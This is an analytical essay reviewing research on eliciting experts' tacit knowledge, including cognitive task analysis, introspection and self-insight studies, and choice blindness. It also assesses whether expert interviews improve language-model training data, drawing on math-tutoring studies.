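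The CTA group had only one surgeon, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the surgeon. The researchers also seem to have measured completeness against the protocol from that surgeon's CTA interview, after an eleventh surgeon approved it. If so, they scored the CTA surgeon against that surgeon's own answers, and the others would be expected to score lower.

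The five surgeons with instruments described the steps of the procedure more completely than the four without, and they needed no probing questions to do so. An annotator always has the equivalent of the instruments, because the reply is on the screen.

| Study | Surgeons who described the procedure unprompted | Decisions they left out | Source of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and colleagues | 3 | 57%, 75% and 62% | CTA interviews with the same 3 |
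| *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* | 3 | 73% on average | CTA interviews with the same 3 and 3 others |
| Clark and colleagues | 4 from memory, 5 with instruments | Nearly 70% | Apparently a CTA interview with 1 other surgeon |

Later writers have turned results like these into a general rule. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, for example, states that clinical teachers can recall only about 30% of automated decisions and strategies. That figure is in line with the table, but the table covers only 15 surgeons and three procedures. The studies are also not very independent, since Clark and Sullivan worked on the first and third, and the second took place at the University of Southern California, where they were based. And the 30% is a share of the items on a pooled list, not of what one person decides automatically.

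A surgeon also gets the same credit on the lists for mentioning an item as for explaining it well. For example, one decision point for the colonoscopy is how far the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads this learns that there is a judgment to make, but not what resistance feels like just before the bowel tears.

### What nurses knew that textbooks didn't

The surgeons' checklists allow a comparison between an expert's unprompted account and what surgeons say under questioning. The studies of neonatal nurses instead compared the nurses' accounts with the published literature. In Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study, nurses described some signs of infection in premature babies that were not in the literature of the time. A companion study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), shows in detail what such interviews produce.

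The illness was necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that kills part of a baby's bowel. It mostly affects babies with a low birth weight and kills 20% to 40% of those who get it. Nurses can easily mistake the early signs for those of an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 14 nurses whose managers had named them as experts and five less experienced nurses. The experts had worked in newborn intensive care for an average of ten years, and the others for an average of two.

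Each critical decision interview lasted an hour and a half to two hours. The nurse first described a baby she had correctly suspected of having the illness, then one she had wrongly suspected, and one whose illness she had missed or mistaken for something else. Militello split the incidents into 117 assessments, starting a new one each time the nurse's view of the baby changed, and recorded the cues and the nurse's level of concern in each. She used these to build a guide with three groups of signs.

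| Group | Signs |
|---|---|
| Early signs in the gut | Swelling belly, feed left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool, visible loops of bowel, vomiting |
| Signs of infection | Poor circulation, changes in colour or activity, more pauses in breathing or episodes of slow heartbeat, unstable temperature, a change in the oxygen the baby needs, "look of the baby" |
| Late signs | Hard, tender or discoloured belly, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool, a dramatic change in any early sign |

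One or two early signs make an experienced nurse suspicious, and she starts looking for more. If she finds two or more along with signs of infection, she will usually call a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that they can stop feeding the baby. Any late sign is an emergency.

Nursing textbooks already included the common signs, but they often mixed early and late signs in one list, without showing their order, and concentrated on the belly. The experienced nurses also judged each sign against the particular baby. If a measurement was out of range, they checked the baby's chart for a harmless explanation before they worried. A researcher who counted only new cues might have concluded that the interviews added very little.

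Counting cues can also mislead in the other direction. A swelling belly and the "look of the baby" count as one cue each, but a new nurse can check the first with a tape measure and can do almost nothing with the second. An annotator who says that a reply "feels off" has given a cue that is just as hard to use as the "look of the baby".

Militello expected the two groups of nurses to differ but found few differences in how they assessed babies. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the strategies. That is plausible, but the less experienced group had only five people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the guide may not represent knowledge that only experts have. A developer paying for a specialist with 20 years' experience would want to check whether one with two years would have said the same.

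Her study also had no plain explanation to compare with the interviews. If she had asked the nurses to write half a page on how to spot the illness, some would surely have separated early signs from late ones. The textbook baseline is still quite a good one for training language models, because the textbooks are already in their training data. An expert adds something only if she goes beyond the textbooks, and what went beyond them in 1995, including Militello's own findings, may be in the training data by now.

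Many CTA studies report what the interviews found without a baseline. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers questioned nine experts about coronary bypass operations, using short videos to prompt their memories. They identified 137 items: 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. The pitfalls sound especially useful for critiques, which are largely about what can go wrong. But the count doesn't show how much the questioning added, because the experts might have listed a hundred of these items unprompted.

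### Interviews against other methods

Several groups of researchers from different fields have directly compared methods of questioning, but they rarely tested the same thing. Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues note in *Eliciting knowledge from experts* that research on judgment, human factors, cognitive science and expert systems had used a variety of methods. Many of the comparisons come from software engineering, where analysts need to learn what a new program should do from its future users, who often can't describe their own work.

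Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, found 564 publications and could use 26 of them. These contained 30 studies, which between them tested 43 techniques on 50 different measures. With so little overlap, Dieste and Juristo couldn't calculate an average effect. They looked instead for studies of similar techniques that pointed the same way, and ended up with 17 conclusions about four methods:

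- interviews
- laddering, in which the interviewer builds a tree of categories by asking what belongs above and below each one
- sorting, in which the expert puts cards into groups
- protocol analysis, in which a researcher studies a recording of the expert thinking aloud

Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, summarise the results and add some newer ones. Interviews gathered the most information, and structured interviews did better than unstructured ones. Laddering was nearly as good. Sorting and protocol analysis were both much less effective, and performed about the same. *Effectiveness of requirements elicitation techniques*, an earlier report from the same project, likewise found that thinking aloud tended to do worse than interviews, and found no sign that the analyst's experience mattered.

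Much of this rests on very few experiments. For example, two experiments support the conclusion that laddering gathers fuller information than sorting, while a third found no difference. Burton, Shadbolt and the same two colleagues ran all three. Unlike the others, the third experiment used participants with little experience. Dieste and colleagues think this is why it tended to find no differences between techniques where other experiments did. If they are right, the choice of method matters more with real experts, and a company that tests its questions on junior staff could wrongly conclude that the wording makes no difference.

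The evidence for structured interviews is also thin. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López cite four experiments by other researchers and say structured interviews did better overall. They consider four too few for a meta-analysis, so they started running their own. The experiments took place in laboratories, often with people playing a role. They also list the interviewer's experience among the things that might change the result, which suggests the earlier finding about analysts didn't settle the question.

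These experiments did not test the critical decision method itself. Their structured interviews used prepared questions, sometimes about a fictional company's ordering system. The results support asking specific questions rather than a general one, but they are little help in choosing which questions to ask a physician.

The poor results for thinking aloud also need interpretation, because an expert who thinks aloud mentions only what the current task brings to mind, while an interviewer can ask about the whole subject. The interview therefore has a large advantage if researchers count facts about the subject. The narrowness of thinking aloud matters less for a critique, which concerns a single piece of work. A think-aloud protocol is also good at preserving the order in which the expert noticed things, which a count of facts doesn't measure.

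Researchers building expert systems also had a reason to undervalue answers that didn't fit an if-then rule, because those were harder to use. "If the belly is hard, call a doctor" fits such a rule better than a nurse's sense that a baby looks different from yesterday, though that sense might be what made her touch the belly. A language model can take in vaguer statements than an expert system could, so the old comparisons may not rank the methods correctly for getting richer critiques from experts.

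### Is it the questions or the extra time?

The reviews offer some evidence that interviews gather more than the other methods in roughly the same time. Dieste and colleagues report that the first review found no difference between the four methods in how long the sessions took or how long the recordings took to transcribe. This matters because if interviews recovered more only by lasting longer, a developer could get the same benefit by telling annotators to slow down.

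However, the finding is fragile. When Dieste and colleagues added newer studies, they withdrew their claim that unstructured interviews and laddering take equally long, because one of those studies contradicted it. They also warn that interviews can be less efficient than laddering or card sorting, even though interviews gather more information overall. In two of the newer studies, a plain unstructured interview was both easier to apply and more efficient than asking people to rate things on scales.

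The test of Applied Cognitive Task Analysis with graduate students held interview time equal, and the official probes gave no overall advantage. But both groups asked questions, so the test can't show whether questioning experts works better than just giving them more time.

The surgical studies did not give each method equal time. In the colonoscopy study, each surgeon taught, then recalled, then answered questions, and Sullivan and colleagues estimate that the whole analysis took about 30 hours. They cite 30 to 35 hours of work as typical for each hour of focused expertise. The team got two documents it could reuse with every later trainee, which may well justify the effort. A critique of one chatbot reply would have to be very valuable to justify even 18 minutes of work, a hundredth of that time.

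Nobody seems to have measured how much interview questions add to experts' critiques. An experiment would need to compare experts who answer questions for ten minutes with experts who spend the same ten minutes adding to their written comments. Without the second group, a 50% improvement, like the one for the cricothyrotomy, is best read as an upper estimate of what the questions contributed.

### Do learners benefit from the extra content?

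Training studies test more directly than item counts whether the recovered items help anybody. Sullivan and colleagues cite two randomised studies in surgery, one of them Sullivan's own, in which trainees learned more from a course based on CTA. In a later trial described in *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay*, surgeons practising hip replacement with CTA-based training worked faster, made fewer errors and positioned the artificial socket more accurately. The same article calls CTA training the most effective kind of cognitive training for novices, citing a meta-analysis by Tofel-Grehl and Feldon among other work.

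These results are more persuasive than the counts, since a trainee who puts the socket in the right place has clearly learned something. But they don't show that the probes caused the learning. A course based on CTA usually gives trainees an organised document that sets out the steps and decisions in order. Sullivan and colleagues gave theirs to trainees before they joined the colorectal service, and the trainees said it helped them prepare. An equally thorough guide that the surgeons had written on their own might have helped almost as much.

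To separate the two, researchers would have to give one group of learners a guide based on interviews and another group a guide of the same length from a different source. Cho and colleagues came close to this with their two guides for novice tutors. The interview-based guide did worse, probably because of how the researchers had condensed the interviews, a step that can drop details the interviews recovered.

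Trainees also start with less knowledge than a current language model. A first-year surgeon may benefit from a written reminder to check whether the patient is tolerating the procedure, but a model will have seen that advice many times. The gains in surgical training are therefore better evidence of the value of the kind of detail the nurses gave, such as which signs come first and which combinations matter, than of how much a model would improve if experts told it more.

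## Are the reasons experts give under questioning the real ones?

If an interviewer asks the physician which words made her think of the heart, she will almost certainly give an answer, but it could be a fluent story that had no part in her judgment. This is the main objection to questioning experts. Counting the steps or cues an interview recovers can't answer it, because a surgeon who mentions eleven more steps when prompted may be adding things she thinks a good surgeon ought to do.

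How much this matters depends on how the developer will use the answer. If the physician says that pain on exertion suggests a heart problem, the developer can check that against medical knowledge, whatever her real reason for voting as she did. Her real reason matters when the developer uses her answer to explain her vote. If she actually preferred reply B because it was longer and sounded more confident, her medical point would still be correct, but anyone who used that point to predict her next vote could easily be wrong.

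### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known case against trusting such explanations is Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

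Polanyi wrote that people know more than they can tell. Nisbett and Wilson add that "we sometimes tell more than we can know". They think people usually explain a choice by judging what could plausibly have caused it, using theories they share with the people around them, rather than by remembering how they made it.

If they are right, an outsider should be able to guess a person's reasons about as well as the person can. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers judged the applicant and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how much such details would influence them.

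| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports against the true effects (correlation) | Readers' reports against outsiders' guesses (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the outsiders correctly identified what had affected the readers' view of the applicant's intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports were close to worthless but still matched the outsiders' guesses.

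On this account, the physician is probably right that the stairs made her think of the heart, because medical training teaches that link explicitly. She is less likely to mention a reply's length or its place on the screen. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen and to blame something that did. So a physician put off by the question reply A never asked might complain about the soft food instead.

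The experiments don't show how often people are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson say openly that they picked situations in which they expected people to misreport their reasons. (They also admit that they were no better than their participants at predicting which details would matter.)

### What the critics replied

Ericsson and Simon replied in 1980 that their own theory predicted these failures. They pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson allowed people a good deal of self-knowledge, including what they were paying attention to, what they felt and planned, and the intermediate results they reached. These are the things Ericsson and Simon think people can report, as distinct from a theory about what caused a choice.

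They argue that many of the questions in the disputed studies prompted participants to infer an answer rather than remember one. One was of the form "You took more shock than average. Why do you suppose you did?" Participants hadn't compared themselves with the average while taking the shocks, so they had no such comparison to remember. Other questions asked how people would have reacted if something had been different, which participants couldn't answer from memory either.

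Ericsson and Simon also blame delay. They say that in most of the studies, too much time had passed for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson say that researchers in the same studies nearly always questioned people immediately, often within seconds. Both could be true, since short-term memory fades quickly. However, Ericsson and Simon concede that the experiments weren't designed to find out what people remembered of their thinking, so their interpretation is partly speculation.

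Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the stocking shoppers may have reported their reasons accurately. The shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right, so suppose each one compared every pair with the one before and switched to the new pair if it seemed no worse. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would lead her to choose the rightmost pair. If she then said she had judged by quality, she would be describing her rule correctly, and position would matter only because it set the order in which she looked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself.

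This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to learn about stockings from them, because they reported a difference in quality where there was none. If an annotator tends to prefer whichever of two similar replies she reads second, her sincere remarks about its clarity could be just as misleading.

The dispute affects how to interpret answers given in the critical decision method. Experts report content when asked what they saw or heard, but they aren't reporting a memory when asked what would have happened otherwise or what a novice would have done. Captain F's list of conditions for attacking a fire from the back is knowledge about fires that other officers can check. It is poor evidence of what he was thinking that night, and he had said that he never considered the back.

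### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

Researchers can also work out what influenced an expert without asking, if she judges enough cases. In policy capturing, they record which cues each case contains and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce her judgments. The formula is

predicted judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

where each x is the value of a cue, each b is the weight on that cue, and b₀ is the starting value when every cue is zero. Regression chooses the weights that make the squared differences between predicted and actual judgments as small as possible in total. The researchers then ask the expert how much each cue mattered to her and compare the two sets of weights.

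Suppose the physician rates the urgency of eight versions of the message about jaw pain, covering every combination of three details. (The numbers are invented.)

| Aches on the stairs | Stops with rest | Aged 61, not 19 | Urgency (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
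| Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 |

Because every combination appears once, the weights are simple differences between averages. The four messages that mention stairs average 7.5 and the other four 3.5, so the stairs are worth 4 points. In the same way, relief with rest is worth 1 point and age 3. With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the fitted policy is

predicted urgency = 1.5 + 4 × stairs + 1 × rest + 3 × age

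Now the physician divides 100 points among the cues according to how much she thinks each one counted. She gives 50 to the stairs, 40 to relief with rest and 10 to age. The fitted weights, converted to the same scale, are 50, 12.5 and 37.5. She is right about the stairs, but she relied on age far more than she thinks and on relief with rest far less.

The formula misses each of her ratings by half a point and accounts for 96% of the variation in them (R² = 0.96). Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) treat R² as a measure of how consistently a judge uses the cues, and the unexplained variation as inconsistency. They also say such models can be useful without copying what happens in the judge's head. The unexplained variation may also reflect cues the researchers left out or a rule that isn't a weighted sum.

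### How well people know their own weights

Nisbett and Wilson cite a 1971 review of studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers. Every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights the experts said they gave each factor and the weights fitted to their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson were more struck that almost all the studies found at least some agreement. They attribute the agreement to the professionals' training, in which they had learned formal rules about which factors should count. The professionals could have recited those rules without making a single judgment.

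So they propose that researchers run a control before crediting an expert with insight, checking whether her stated weights predict her judgments any better than the weights she would state beforehand or attribute to a typical colleague. A developer could use the same control. If the physician's reasons are the ones she would attribute to any physician, they may be sound, but she could have given them without seeing the replies.

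People seem to find it easier to recognise their judgment policies than to describe them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could recognise their own policy among several, so a person who states her weights inaccurately may still know something about them.

The evidence on doctors is less encouraging. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports that 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from sets that included other doctors'. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had fitted to their decisions. In a second study, the researchers recorded what information 30 family doctors looked at before deciding. The doctors' ratings of what had influenced them resembled what they had looked at, but not what had affected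 their decisions. They may have known what they paid attention to and assumed it had influenced them. This is close to what Ericsson and Simon would predict.

The most favourable results are also the most recent. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), members of the American public chose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. People then stated how much weight they had put on each attribute. The average correlation between a person's stated weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

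About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Morris and colleagues also paid observers to work out the weights from a complete record of someone else's choices, and the choosers reported their own weights more accurately than the observers inferred them. That contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people have no advantage over outsiders. Newell and Shanks list several earlier studies that found the same advantage.

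Part of the improvement may come from better models. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but only 40% of people in the 2025 studies did. The rest took shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, warned that a mismatch between stated and fitted weights does not necessarily mean poor self-knowledge, because the error may lie in the expert's description or in the statistics.

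These participants were not experts, and they chose between neat lists of attributes. A chatbot's reply comes without such a list, so researchers have to decide which cues to record. Regression can assign a weight to a cue, such as a missing question, only if they included it. Policy capturing can therefore test cues that an interview has suggested, but it is a poor way to discover new ones.

### Defending a choice nobody made

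In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Johansson and Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose between two faces. In some trials, they secretly swapped the faces and asked people why they had picked the one they had in fact rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect known as choice blindness.

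In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online workers each judge 20 pairs of short chatbot replies. After some of the choices, a new page showed the selected reply alone and asked for a justification. For four of the 20 pairs, the page instead showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four of theirs. One worker had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" and repeated the false claim as the reason for preferring it.

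The 91% figure probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker wrote that this was not the reply they had chosen. Someone who noticed but assumed the website had made a mistake, or who only criticised the reply, counted as having missed the swap. About 40% of the workers showed some sign of awareness. Nine never objected to a swap but described it in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the original reply better than the one on the page, as if the worker remembered the real choice.

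The workers' preferences were probably also weak. The task required fluent English but no specialist knowledge, and the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not far above chance. A physician who had rejected reply A as dangerous would surely be more likely to notice the error if she were congratulated on choosing it.

Ordinary annotation forms don't swap replies, and a developer can prevent accidental mix-ups by keeping both replies on the screen with the chosen one marked. Even then, a specific, fluent critique is not in itself evidence that the reason came before the vote, because the justifications people wrote for swaps they hadn't noticed were as long as the genuine ones and took as long to write.

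### When giving reasons changes the preference

Giving reasons can also change the judgment they are meant to explain. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students tasted and rated five strawberry jams, and some listed their reasons for liking or disliking each one before rating them. The ratings of students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with those of trained tasters from a consumer magazine (an average correlation of 0.55), but the ratings of students who listed reasons hardly agreed with them at all (0.11). Wilson and Schooler think these students focused on qualities that were easy to put into words, then adjusted their ratings to fit.

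Other psychologists took up the broader idea that people should leave complicated decisions to unconscious processes, but it has not held up well. Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence that such processes influence decisions. *Is the unconscious, if it exists, a superior decision maker?* (2014), a commentary on their review, adds that there is no convincing evidence that unconscious processes make better decisions than conscious thought.

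This criticism does not undermine the narrower finding about reasons. But the students had no practice at judging jam, whereas a specialist may have spent years defending her judgments to colleagues. Her reasons are more likely to concern the things that matter, so stating them could improve her vote, just as thinking through a problem aloud sometimes improves the answer. Since giving reasons could make her vote better or worse, a developer should record the vote before asking for them. If the expert then wants to change her vote, the developer can keep both versions and ask what changed her mind.

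### Would the expert say the same thing twice?

Researchers can check the reliability of a critical decision interview by interviewing the same expert again about the same incident, or by having two analysts code one transcript separately. Both are worth doing, but good agreement would not show that the expert's reasons were true.

An expert who invents a reason in the first interview may remember it and repeat it in the second, so disagreement between the interviews is more informative than agreement. Disagreement has several possible causes, though. The expert may have forgotten details, or she may judge differently from one day to the next. If the physician rates the same eight messages again next month and gives different numbers, one fixed set of reasons can't explain both sets of ratings. Interviews about past incidents also risk hindsight bias, because the expert already knows how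 things turned out.

Agreement between analysts depends heavily on what they have to decide. In Wu's experiment, two of the language models used as coders agreed on every case about whether a worker had explicitly objected to a swap. Deciding which reply a justification was about was harder. After a first round of coding and a manual check, a second panel of models recategorized 13 of the justifications that had seemed to describe the swapped reply. Analysts who must identify the cue behind an expert's remark have an even harder task. If they all believe in the recognition-primed model, they may also agree because they share that theory.

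### Questions that leave less room for invention

Interviewers get more trustworthy answers if they ask what the expert noticed before they ask why it mattered. The physician doesn't need a theory of her own judgment to report that she went back to the words "climbs stairs". Once she has given a reason, she may remember noticing whatever supports it. Klein's team avoided asking "why" for a similar reason.

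The interviewer should also avoid putting the answer in the question. Ericsson and Simon give the example of asking people who have just solved a problem whether they used subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because people can easily say it without remembering anything. If they immediately name particular subgoals that fit the problem, the answer probably came from memory. Likewise, a physician can simply agree when asked, "Did it bother you that the reply never asked about her chest?" If the interviewer instead asks, "Was there anything you expected to find and didn't?", the physician has to identify any omission.

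Persistent questioning can also lead people to give the wrong reason. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, people had to work out how to bring together two hanging cords. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they usually thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Most said that the idea had just come to them. After persistent probing, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. But Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

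Ericsson and Simon describe another study, in which a boy had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. He said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters pressed him, he gave a wrong description. His first answer had been accurate, so interviewers and forms should allow "I don't know" as an answer. An interviewer who goes on to ask more pointed questions should note which answers came only after them.

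When an expert's stated reason would affect training, the strongest check is a contrast probe that changes the cue the expert cited. Nisbett and Wilson did this with a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version that described the baby's messy crib, and 86% of them said the description had increased the scene's emotional impact. Other students read the scene without the description and reported almost the same impact, within a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale.

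A developer could treat reply A the same way. If the physician says its worst fault is the missing question about chest tightness, the developer can add the question and have the reply rated again. The new ratings should come mainly from physicians who haven't seen the original, since the first physician will remember her complaint and may feel obliged to reward the correction. If the revised reply scores no higher, the omission probably didn't cause the low rating, unless another fault, such as sending the patient to a dentist, was enough by itself to keep the rating low.

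## What happened when experts were interviewed to make data for language models?

A developer may not need to know whether an expert's stated reasons are the real ones, as long as a model gives better answers after learning from them. The fullest attempt to find out whether such reasons help a model comes from primary-school mathematics, where researchers interviewed teachers about what to say when a pupil makes a mistake.

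### Four teachers and three questions

Many American school districts buy online tutoring for pupils who have fallen behind. The tutors are often beginners, who tend to respond to a mistake by saying "good try" and then asking again or giving away the answer. *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Bridge, a method their Stanford team developed to capture how experienced teachers respond to such mistakes.

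The team worked with four teachers, three with more than eight years' experience and one with six. Two helped develop the method and the other two checked it. In the first weeks, a researcher gave the teachers about 20 excerpts at a time from real tutoring chats, each containing a pupil's mistake and the tutor's response. The teachers rewrote each response to make it more useful and caring. Then they met the researcher to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why.

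After four meetings, the team noticed that the teachers would form a view of what the pupil understood, choose a way to respond, and have a purpose in mind for that response. The team turned this into three steps, each with a list of options.

| Step | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the pupil's error | 7 | Guessed, misread the question, made a careless slip, had the right idea |
| Choose a strategy | 11 | Ask a question, give a hint, simplify the problem |
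| Identify the intention | 11 | Motivate the pupil, diagnose the mistake, get the pupil to elaborate |

This is a light form of cognitive task analysis. The questions cover cues and goals, but the researchers don't seem to have asked what the teachers had expected or what a novice would miss, even though a novice's reply was available. They also asked "why" directly, which Klein's team avoided. The teachers were probably less likely than usual to invent reasons, since they had recently rewritten the replies and could look at them again.

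Teachers then used the scheme on 700 conversations, picking an option for each step and writing a better reply. Each conversation took them 2 to 10 minutes, which costs roughly $1.30 to $6.70 at $40 an hour. That is very cheap by the standards of CTA. The team did the interviewing once, and the teachers could reuse the results hundreds of times.

### When the model made its own decisions

To find out whether the scheme helped, the team asked three language models to respond to pupils' mistakes. Each model worked under four conditions. It replied directly, or it first received a teacher's choices for the three steps, made its own choices, or received choices picked at random. Other teachers, recruited online, compared each reply with the original tutor's without knowing who had written which. They rated usefulness, care, how human the reply sounded and which one they would rather use, on a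 scale from −2 (the original is much better) to 2 (the new one is much better). The averages were:

| Decisions the model worked from | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| A teacher's | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Its own | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The replies that the teachers had written themselves averaged 1.02.

GPT-4, one of the best models available in 2023, clearly did better with the scheme. Random decisions made its replies worse than no decisions at all, so the decisions had to suit the pupil. But it made almost no difference whether a teacher or GPT-4 made them. The three-step scheme may therefore contain more of the teachers' knowledge than the decisions they made for each conversation. If so, a developer could interview a few teachers, give the model the resulting steps, and save the cost of hundreds of annotations.

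The raters judged only 40 replies per condition, so the study could have missed a real difference of one or two tenths of a point. The team also didn't test whether GPT-4 improved when it thought about the pupil's mistake before replying but didn't have the teachers' menus. Some of the gain may therefore come from thinking first, which newer models often do anyway.

The raters also compared single replies, so their ratings couldn't account for repetition across replies. GPT-4's decisions were less varied than the teachers', and its replies relied heavily on asking pupils to explain how they had arrived at their answer. This is a good question to ask once, but a pupil who heard it after every mistake would soon get tired of it.

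The two weaker models don't fit a simple story. GPT-3.5 did worse with its own decisions than with none, apparently because it nearly always chose to correct the mistake, so it did need the teachers. Llama 2 did best with its own decisions and slightly worse with a teacher's than with none. (Wang and colleagues write that the teachers' decisions significantly improved the overall score of all three models, but their own table contradicts this for Llama 2.)

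Even when GPT-4 was given a teacher's decisions, its responses fell short of the teachers' own. In one conversation, a pupil suggested that 15 − 6 is 11. The teacher told the pupil to start at 15 and count down six numbers. Without a teacher's decisions, GPT-4 congratulated the pupil as if 11 were correct. With them, it split 15 into 10 and 5, took 6 from the 10, and added the 5 back. Both methods are sound, but counting down is probably easier for a child who is guessing. The menus had no option for "count down", so the labels recorded what kind of help the teacher gave but not the method the teacher used.

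### Working out the steps from what teachers wrote

If experts struggle to describe what they do, a developer could skip the interview and have a model study their work. Cho and colleagues did this with the Bridge conversations to make one of the two guides for novice tutors described earlier. GPT-4o compared novices' and teachers' replies to the same mistakes and produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and checking for understanding. The other guide, which came from interviews, was the Bridge scheme.

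Unlike policy capturing, this works from ordinary text and produces written instructions instead of weights.

Besides the test with novices, Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes using each guide, and they added a guide that GPT-4o had written without seeing any conversations. GPT-4o also scored all the replies out of ten.

| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: gain over no guide | Novices: how far below the teachers they scored |
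|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0.843 |
| Interview scheme | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from no conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o's steps, from 320 conversations | 0.716 | −0.088 |

GPT-4o's replies scored 0.246 points higher with the steps inferred from the teachers' replies than with the interview scheme. For novices the difference was 0.517 points, which was enough to bring them level with the teachers.

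The third row of the table counts more heavily against interviewing, because a scheme developed over months of work with experienced teachers scored about the same as a list GPT-4o wrote from general knowledge. A developer considering paying for interviews should try that list first.

However, much of this depends on how warm the replies were. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, using the inferred steps instead of the interview scheme raised its scores by 0.448 points for caring, 0.119 for sounding human and 0.170 for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness could be chance (p = 0.063). The novices' results had the same pattern.

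GPT-4o was also grading guides and replies it had written itself. Cho and colleagues checked its ratings against those of eight experienced tutors, who rated 40 of the replies. GPT-4o ranked the replies in much the same order as the tutors for caring (a correlation of 0.79) but less so for usefulness (0.54), which matters more. It may therefore have missed a real difference in usefulness, in either direction.

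The researchers then rescored the replies with Grok, a model from another company, and repeated the whole reply test with two of Anthropic's Claude models. The inferred steps still beat the interview scheme, but the interview scheme did better with an older and weaker Claude model.

Another reason to doubt the model's scores is that they differ from human teachers' ratings in the Bridge study. GPT-4o rated the replies based on the inferred steps 0.675 points above the teachers' own and, by subtraction, rated even its unguided replies about level with the teachers'. In the Bridge study, human teachers had rated the teachers' replies well above those of every unguided model. This is a big change, even though the models were different and Cho and colleagues had redefined usefulness to penalise giving away the answer.

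If the guide GPT-4o extracted leads to replies that score higher than the experts' own, it may be good advice rather than a description of how the experts think. To show that the steps describe the teachers' thinking, the researchers would have to use them to predict what a teacher would do next, much as researchers can test a fitted policy on new cases.

### Was it a fair test of interviewing?

The scheme came from one set of meetings with four teachers, and the team built it as labels for annotators, but Cho and colleagues treat it as the best that experts could do at putting their knowledge into words. The comparison lists only the scheme's options, such as "right-idea" and "imprecise". It leaves out the Bridge paper's explanation and example for each error type, but includes a sentence or two of explanation for each of GPT-4o's eight steps. The scheme also didn't need to include instructions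 to be useful and caring, because the prompts in the Bridge study already gave the models those instructions.

In Bridge, a teacher identifies the error, strategy and intention before writing a reply. The interview scheme therefore probably also shaped the replies in the conversations that GPT-4o learned from, and it may deserve some of the credit for the inferred steps.

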